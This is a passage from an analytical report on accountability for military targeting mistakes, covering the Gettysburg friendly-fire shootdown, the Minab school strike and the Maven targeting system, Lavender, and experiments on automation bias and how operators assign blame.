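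The investigators also concluded that the admiral in command of the group should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding standard, because he had a minute and a half to learn of the mistake, understand it and get an order through. Their criticism of the preparations is stronger, because the Navy had months to prepare. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the Gettysburg had spent only seven days with the group it was supposed to defend. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes and did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Some of its sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours.

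Business Insider, which read the investigation before its release, reported that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system the cruiser used to share information with other forces. So officers above the captain knew that the ship had trouble exchanging tracks, and still made it responsible for telling friend from enemy for the whole group. When he signed the report, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, took some of the blame, which few senior officers in any of these cases did in public. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group.

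#### A sanction or the end of a tour

Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown and long before the Navy published its findings. Sources disagree about whether this was a punishment. Air Force Times wrote that he "was relieved from his post" and, in the same sentence, that the Navy would not specify its other accountability actions, which implies that his removal was one of them. The Washington Times described his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour, but noted that the redacted report leaves open whether the Navy fired him. Navy officials said at the time that the change of command was on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), which called a ceremony at sea uncommon.

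The Navy uses the word "relieved" whenever one captain takes over from another, so it doesn't show whether Hodges was punished. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) used it of Hodges in that sense, quoted his thanks to the crew and did not mention the shootdown. He had taken command in February 2023 and served almost two years, which suggests a normal end of tour but doesn't rule out a quiet penalty. Eyer thought that the Navy had not fired Hodges but that his career was over anyway.

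The Navy has published no sanction against anyone else either. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official said that it had taken action "across all the operators involved", ranging from the loss of a watch qualification to proceedings under military law. He felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world". The Navy has a reasonable interest in protecting junior sailors from public abuse, but that interest is much weaker for captains and admirals. Because the penalties are secret, the public cannot tell whether the people who had cut the training were punished. Even the airmen did not know what action had been taken. Investigators found that an account of the shootdown had reached social media partly because the aircrew were upset at an apparent lack of accountability.

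The repairs are better documented. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and began 15 training initiatives. Other ships are probably safer as a result. But John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on the rest rules that followed the McCain collision, told WHRO that they do not apply in the same way to carrier strike groups.

### Comparing the sanctions

| Case | Deaths | What misled the crew | People with time to act on a warning | Heaviest sanction made public | What changed |
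|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | Wrong identification code, misread altitude | Few; the captain heard a doubt minutes before firing | None | Displays, research on stress |
| Patriots, 2003 | 3 | Aircraft that looked like missiles | Testers, programme officials, senior commanders | None | Software, training, authority to fire |
| McCain, 2017 | 10 | Steering that moved to another console | Officials responsible for equipment and training | Captain's conviction, removal of senior commanders | Throttles, training, rest rules |
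| PS752, 2020 | 176 | Misaligned radar | Officials who left the airspace open | 13 years in prison for the unit's commander | Little known |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | Faulty identification and data links | Captain, strike group and fleet commanders | None | Aegis software, training |

Punishment was only loosely related to whether people could have foreseen the harm. The link was clearest in the McCain case, where the Navy punished a captain who had turned down a sensible precaution and also removed commanders responsible for his crew's training. In other cases, officials had evidence of the danger, from years of Patriot test results and hours of airline departures over Tehran, but none of them is known to have been punished for ignoring it. Poor training was a problem in most of the cases. Investigators usually examined the crews' conduct first, although crews do not design their own training.

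Publicity explains some of the difference. The McCain was the second American destroyer in one summer to lose sailors in a collision, and Congress and the victims' families wanted to know why. Iran faced protests at home and pressure from the governments whose citizens had died. The Vincennes killed more people than all the other failures in the table combined, but most of the dead were citizens of a hostile country, and the American government had defended the captain from the first day.

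The type of error may matter as much. Navies have long dismissed captains for collisions, while armed forces tend to forgive mistakes made under attack, partly because they don't want the next crew to hesitate. Two accidents during the Truman's deployment allow an unusually close comparison. In February 2025, seven weeks after the shootdown, the carrier hit a merchant ship near the Suez Canal, and nobody was seriously hurt. The Navy dismissed the carrier's captain about a week later and said publicly that it had lost confidence in him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) repeats in its official summary that he was dismissed, but does not mention the captain of the Gettysburg, whose ship had shot down an American jet and nearly hit another. Both men were responsible for everything their ships did, and investigators judged both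 accidents preventable.

Five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly as there may have been secret penalties that would change the pattern. The cases are also unrepresentative, because people remember them for the size of the disaster or the quality of the inquiry. They leave out failures that nobody investigated properly, where scapegoating would be hardest to detect. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 can't be added yet, because its cause is still in dispute.

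Like the Patriot, the other machines were older systems that did not learn from data. Investigators could point to a misaligned radar, a steering mode or a message stuck in a computer, and somebody could then fix it. If they found no such fault in a newer system, a captain's decision to fire would still be on the record, and an inquiry could even more easily stop at that decision.

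## AI-supported targeting and the Minab school strike

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders used software called the Maven Smart System to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That morning, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and people soon asked whether an AI had picked it. The evidence so far points mainly to an old database entry that nobody corrected, and to commanders who had been told that such entries were out of date.

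### How Maven turns data into targets

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current version, which the data company Palantir builds. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024 and now draws on more. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target in the images, and a human analyst checks the label. When an operator selects a target, an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it. The operator can order the strike from the same screen. Users can also question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands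 of detections using large language models, which were Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike.

Fixed military sites are added to target lists more slowly. Analysts study a base in peacetime, record what each building is for and store the entry in a central database, where it may stay for years. In wartime, planners pick sites from the database and commanders decide which to attack. Software like Maven can show these sites on the same map as new detections and match each one with a weapon.

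People therefore make decisions at several points. A US admiral quoted by Newswav, a news app, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But a commander who approves a building because the database lists it as military is relying on whoever wrote the entry. A second approval based on the same record adds little assurance, as with the Patriot batteries that may both have picked up the same false missile track.

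Maven saves a great deal of work. Its founding director, Drew Cukor, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Armed forces can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. CSIS puts the number of targets attacked on the first day in Iran at ten times what was possible before Maven, so much of that time evidently went into attacking more targets.

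Planners could prepare fixed targets before the war, so nobody had to choose them at the pace of 1,000 in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If comparing a target's entry with recent imagery takes half an hour, checking 1,000 entries would take 500 hours, or about a working week for a dozen analysts.

### The morning of the strike

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The school was also easy to find online, where Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found a local business listing and dozens of photographs of the pupils.

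American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 local time. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that staff started calling parents at about ten o'clock to collect their children, before the authorities announced that all schools would close. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, when parents were still on their way. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, says at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next to the school.

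Counts of the dead vary. Airwars, in an assessment last updated in October, gives at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. The Washington Post (2026) cited Iranian state media as saying at least 175 were killed, and state media later gave 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. The counts may differ partly because they cover different groups of people. Reuters attributes the figure of 175 to Iranian officials and applies it to everyone killed in Minab that day, when missiles also hit at least six buildings in the military compound. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, reported that more than 100 children were killed.

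### A missed note and an ignored warning

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, although the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

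The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, passed the building to Central Command with a code labelling it a military target, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. It is less clear what kind of target planners thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that planners had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

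The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence went up. An analyst looking closely at those images might have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base, so old imagery alone does not explain the mistake. Someone probably accepted the existing label without checking it against the images.

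Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

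American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but reporters could not establish whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

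The explanations based on the missed note and the ignored warnings can both be true. Without the note, commanders had no particular reason to think that this building was a school, so they could not have foreseen that the strike would hit one. They could still have foreseen the risk, because anyone who knows that a list of buildings is years out of date knows that some of them will have changed hands, and that an attack on the whole list may kill whoever uses them now. Colonel Baker, in the earlier example, relied on a false error rate because nobody had warned of the danger. According to CNN, the commanders who approved the Minab strike had been warned and had no error rate to rely on.

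### What AI did and may have done

AI played a large part in the campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. No reporter has shown that Maven chose the school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. The article explains that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that analysts had identified long before.

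These denials come from unnamed officials, some of whom may have had reasons to protect a system on which the Pentagon was spending billions. Air Force Times reported that House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school. AI's role in the strike was still unclear when Klare wrote in May. Accounts of Claude's part in the campaign also conflict. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets.

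Air Force Times also cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old, and they bear little on Minab because they measure how well software recognises an object in a picture. The planners of the Minab strike knew they were looking at a building but were wrong about who used it.

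Maven could still have contributed to the strike even if it chose no targets. It may have ranked the faulty entry, matched it with a missile, and displayed it beside fresh intelligence, making the entry look equally reliable. It also made the long list of targets possible. With a tenth as many targets, commanders might have postponed striking the Minab compound, or a planner might have had time to look up the address. Nobody outside the inquiry can test either idea.

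Better automation might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target entry with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Even a crude check might have turned up the Minab school's business listing.

### The inquiry

According to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Cohen's sources say that by about then the military had finished the first two stages of its routine damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. On 11 March the press reported the preliminary finding of an internal investigation.

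Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that month that a general from outside Central Command would lead a command investigation, according to the radio station WFMD. The inquiry fell under Army Regulation 15-6, the Army's procedure for administrative investigations, which establish facts and make recommendations but cannot convict or punish anyone. The general submitted a report in April to Central Command, which kept it.

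The third stage of the damage assessment normally follows soon after a noteworthy strike. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. By early July nobody had ordered this stage, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented. They suspected a political motive, because the agency's review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites a year earlier had contradicted the president's claims, and its director had later been fired. But another official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was supposed to replace the third stage, and that it took time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

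That explanation makes some sense, since the agency had supplied the target code and would have been reviewing its own work. But it does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigator had learned from interviews. American commanders were still attacking targets in Iran, and the interviews could have helped them avoid repeating the mistake.

In July about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and the head of Central Command to demand an unclassified account (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 13 July 2026). Trump said he did not think "there can be a conclusive report", though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had officially acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with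 its strikes on the base.

The latest news of the report came in October, when Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections, although the report had been almost finished for months. No published version had surfaced by early December.

Nobody is publicly known to have lost a post, received a reprimand or faced a charge over the strike. The Pentagon may have imposed penalties in secret, as the Navy did after the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The official's remark about years of failures at several levels is a good reason not to put all the blame on one commander. But it could also be used to justify holding nobody to account, unless the Pentagon says who was responsible at each level.

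### How lawyers read the strike

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong if the reports are right, because checking was plainly feasible. Reporters found the school with an internet search, and the Pentagon could also have used its satellites.

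Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, is more pessimistic about what the law can do. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she agrees that nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully, and that a state is not responsible unless it broke international law. But she thinks these standards leave a loophole for accidents, whose victims get neither a conviction nor compensation.

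That loophole may not cover the Minab strike as easily as she fears. If Human Rights Watch is right about precautions, the United States broke international law and owes reparation, even though nobody meant to hit a school. The practical problem is finding a court that could order it to pay.

An honest belief that the building was military defeats a criminal charge of intentionally attacking civilians. But Marta Bo, whose dispute with Heller over the responsibility gap was partly about recklessness, argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. On her view, a court could infer from what an officer failed to check that the officer knew of the danger and accepted it. The database warnings would make that inference easier because a prosecutor could point to a message about the risk.

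The officer would probably answer that the risk was justified. That is a good answer for a missile launcher about to fire, when people could die while the officer waits for new pictures. It is much weaker for a building on a naval base, which would still have been there the next day. Commanders might reply that surprise matters most in the first hours of a war, but that is a reason to do the checks earlier, while preparing the list.

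A prosecutor would have more trouble deciding whom to charge. The warnings seem to have covered many targets, and several senior commanders may have shared the decision to bypass those warnings. The officer who approved the strike on this building might have known only that others had already cleared the target. The International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the United Nations Security Council referred the case, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the court. Even then, recklessness would probably not be enough for a conviction. An American court-martial for negligence would require the armed forces to charge their own senior commanders.

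### Mistaken strikes without AI

Armed forces have made similar mistakes, and punished few people for them, in strikes that nobody blamed on AI. The closest parallel to Minab is the American attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015. The gunship's crew had the coordinates of a building that the Taliban had reportedly seized, but the aircraft's systems pointed to an empty field. The crew instead chose the nearest large building that seemed to fit the description they had heard over the radio, which was the hospital. A minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the list of protected sites. In Kunduz, as in Minab, the armed forces already had information that could have saved the victims. The military disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz attack, with penalties that included reprimands and removal from command.

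In August 2021, American drone operators followed a car through Kabul for about eight hours, believing that the driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an aid organisation, and the supposed explosives were probably containers of water. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake after journalists had traced the driver. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law, and that December the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

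Israel acted faster after its drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, a food charity, in Gaza on 1 April 2024. The charity had cleared its route with the Israeli military, but officers believed they had seen a gunman with the convoy, and drones hit three of its cars one after another. Within four days the military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more senior commanders, including the head of its Southern Command.

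The victims' nationalities probably contributed to the speed. Britain, Australia, Poland and the United States all had citizens among the victims and demanded an explanation, much as Canada had after Major Schmidt bombed its soldiers. The Kabul family had no such government to demand an explanation for it, since the Taliban had just taken power, and the children of Minab were citizens of a country that the United States was bombing.

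Discipline after these strikes was administrative or absent, and it depended little on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The Kabul operators watched their target for hours and received no penalty. That makes it hard to attribute the lack of known sanctions after Minab to AI. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan, so armed forces have long experience of this kind of error. Under President Biden, the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce such errors and hired about 166 people. Crootof writes that the department under Hegseth abolished the programme's posts and institutions. That decision, which did not depend on AI, removed some of the people most likely to have questioned an old entry.

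### Lavender and the case for a new gap

If AI creates a different kind of gap, it is more likely to appear where software proposes the target. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to propose targets in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told him it scored residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The military had checked a sample by hand and found the program right about 90% of the time, and officers then treated its output almost as an order. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

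The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently to confirm that an attack was lawful.

In both accounts, software combined intelligence about individuals and a person made the decision to attack. The accounts differ on whether the software's output was in effect a list of people to kill, and on how carefully anyone checked it. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but they described their own part in the killing, which gives them some credibility. The military has an obvious interest in denying their account, and its statement gave no figures for the time spent on each target or the number of errors. Its rule requiring an independent check may well exist, but that does not prove that tired officers followed it in the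 first weeks of a war.

If Abraham's account is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. Confirming that a target was male would catch few of these errors, since most of the wrongly marked people were presumably men. The Kabul operators could tell a court what they had seen that made them think the driver was a bomber. An officer who approved a name from Lavender after 20 seconds might have nothing to describe except the score. At Minab, by contrast, investigators can in principle identify the person who last reviewed the building and the commanders who bypassed the warnings.

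Even if Lavender worked as Abraham reported, whoever approved it would bear some blame, because they had seen the error rate in the sample and decided that 20 seconds was long enough to check each name.

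## Experiments on operators' judgement and on blame

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name from a program like Lavender can save a wrongly marked person only by noticing the program's mistake. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people notice mistakes by automated systems. Some have tested whether people notice more of them when they expect to answer for the result, and others have asked whom the public blames when a machine and its operator cause harm.

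### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus because the software calls it a tank. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer overlooks a school because the software didn't flag it.

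*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and the map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

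The aid still prevented more mistakes than it caused. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for students without it. But they could have avoided the mistakes it caused by looking at their instruments. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes, which is all that a foreseeable risk amounts to, did not stop them from following it when it was wrong.

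Suppose Colonel Ames, whose targeting system misidentifies 2% of its targets, added officers to approve each of the 200 engagements. If those officers followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, they would stop only one or two of the four mistaken strikes.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that professional training did not eliminate either kind of error. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they often remembered seeing expected signs of trouble that had never appeared. An operator who is honest with investigators may therefore still remember evidence for a machine's warning that was never on the screen.

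Skitka's team also tested whether a second person would catch the errors. Pairs missed as many events that the automated aid failed to report, and followed as many wrong instructions, as people working alone. Teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported events. That is plausible, because a wary person can question a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when the aid gives none.

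### Telling good advice from bad

In most recent experiments, people give an answer, see the machine's advice and can then change their answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. Switch fraction is how often people abandon their own answer for the machine's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the machine's answer. If an analyst counts 10 soldiers in a picture, the software counts 20 and the analyst settles on 15, the weight of advice is 0.5.

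Neither measure shows whether the person was right to change their judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore separates over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A person can avoid one of these errors without checking the advice, by always rejecting it or always accepting it. They rely on a machine appropriately only if they can tell its good advice from bad.

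Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on military decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. A supposed AI system or human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

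People with a little knowledge of AI followed it most. After the researchers allowed for other differences, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is modest, and very few people were at the expert end, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect sign of bias, since half the advice was right.

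*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often. They switched to it in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model puts the rates at about 8% and 18%.

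The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Because officers take test results seriously, a false error rate like the one Colonel Baker received could mislead them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, answering 77% correctly during practice against the civilians' 52%, although the statistical model accounts for this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only when advice appeared.

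#### How common is distrust?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust machines more often than they trust them too much. Distrust was probably less common than the 45% figure suggests, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it could be counted as rejecting correct advice.

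They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their totals do not fit this description. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind, and their analysis includes 516. In many of the 229 supposed rejections, the cadet may therefore have agreed with the AI.

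Better evidence of distrust comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a November experiment whose researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. The advice was correct in 20.8% of trials and wrong in 9.7%, so about two out of three overrides were mistakes. The researchers also gave some participants richer displays of the AI's advice. These changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell correct advice from wrong advice. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have clear displays and explainable technology. This result is a reason to test whether a display improves decisions before counting it as a safeguard.

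Too much distrust of software can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner that the ship's Aegis system had tracked correctly. The example is awkward because several crew members misread or misreported the data, rather than reading it correctly and refusing to believe it. A commander who ignored a system's accurate warning that a building was full of civilians would be a clearer example.

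Surveys can mislead because people do not always act on the trust they express. Skitka's students had a sensible opinion of their automated aid, yet most of them followed it when it was wrong. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, worked under some human control and was subject to international rules. Lushenko thinks this contradicts the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The survey shows that senior officers have sensible opinions about AI, but not whether they would act on them.

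### Advice that nobody can check

The cadets could picture the aircraft again and compare it with a guide, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had only a faint memory to rely on. They saw eight pictures of places in about five seconds, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. The researchers then showed them one picture again without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, hear a robot's opinion, choose again and decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

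The robot told participants it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory reversed their identification in 58% of cases, and the 423 people online did so in 67%. The laboratory group was right in 72% of trials on their own, but in only 54% after the robot disagreed. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Making the robot look or talk more like a human had little effect.

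Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI. Participants had nothing to check and never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so it would be unfair to call them careless. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and anyone who believed that would be sensible to defer to it. People who felt sure of their first answer were more likely to keep it, and participants were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

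*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar effect in a task closer to Lavender's. Participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. No one who chose without advice picked the person labelled C, but 35% of another group did after researchers told them that an AI had identified C. Those who did said they trusted AI, and several wrote that it could not be wrong. Like an officer who sees only a name and a score, they had no good evidence of their own.

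In these experiments, the rate at which people deferred to the machine ranged from 8% of wrong advice among West Point cadets to 67% of random disagreements among Holbrook's online participants. Much of the difference is probably because the cadets could work out the right answer from a picture and a guide, while Holbrook's participants could not. But people may be too busy to look at good evidence. Skitka's students had perfect gauges and still followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, because they were also flying an aircraft and the machine was usually right.

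Machines can influence moral choices as well as factual judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a realistic command exercise. They then had to decide how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets moved towards that option, whether the adviser was a robot (49%) or a human (48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answers again.

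The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. It still suggests that the order in which a commander hears arguments can affect who dies. An inquiry would struggle to call either choice an error, and would probably record only that the commander had made the choice.

### Feeling responsible

A commander can be responsible under the regulations without feeling responsible at the moment of decision. Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects a sense of agency. They measure it by asking people about it directly or by having them estimate the time between an action and its result. People who feel in control usually judge that interval to be shorter.

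*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators. They saw the number of enemies and the risk to civilians, then decided whether to attack. They sometimes worked with an AI that favoured attacking, sometimes with a cautious AI and sometimes alone. In morally difficult cases their decisions shifted with the AI's advice, and they said they felt less responsible when working with either AI. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases. The cadets may have felt closely involved in the action while believing that they shared responsibility for it, or the two measures may capture different things.

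*Split-Second Decisions* extended this work to cadets and serving officers. The AI sometimes gave obviously wrong advice, and participants with AI support made more wrong and morally questionable decisions as a result. They also felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially when they had little time, but seemed to regain some of that feeling when they saw it make a mistake. Time pressure did not make them follow bad advice more often.

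The finding about time pressure is surprising, but it does not show that 20 seconds is enough to check a target. A person can reject obviously wrong advice immediately and gains little from another minute. But if checking means comparing a database entry with new satellite pictures, as it did at Minab, nobody can do it in 20 seconds, however responsible they feel.

Automation and military life may both weaken the sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, in which people felt less in control as the system took over more of the work. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* reports that civilians felt less agency when following orders than when choosing freely. Junior cadets showed no clear difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they could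 choose. A brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone.

Overriding a system that headquarters has approved may feel to a junior officer rather like disobeying headquarters, though none of these studies shows that cadets will obey machines. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* links a weaker sense of agency with less effort and attention, and an officer needs both to check a target properly. A rule that makes people fully responsible could counter this effect if it also made them feel responsible.

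### Whether accountability makes people check

Champagne and Tonkens expected officers who accepted blame in advance to work harder to make weapons safe. The most direct test of this idea is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students flew simulated flights with an automated aid. Some expected to justify their overall performance to the researchers. Others expected to justify only one of three things, which were the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or their work with the joystick. A further group had nothing to justify.

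People held accountable for overall performance or for accuracy made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Those held accountable for speed or for the joystick task showed no such improvement. Holding people responsible can therefore make them more careful, depending on what they are responsible for.

This supports the full-responsibility doctrine, which resembles accountability for overall performance. But armed forces also judge units on other things. If commanders praise a targeting cell for the number of targets it produces each day, its officers are in practice accountable for speed, even though regulations make the commander responsible for every mistake. Before the Minab strike, senior officers reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence in the rush to supply targets, although the regulations already made them fully responsible.

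The students' situation also differed from a commander's. Their gauges were always right, so being careful always worked. They knew they would have to explain themselves however well they did, whereas a commander usually has to explain only the strikes that go wrong, and only if somebody finds out. The students also risked only some embarrassment. An officer may lose a career and so has more reason to hide mistakes, an effect the experiment could not measure.

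#### Later and earlier tests

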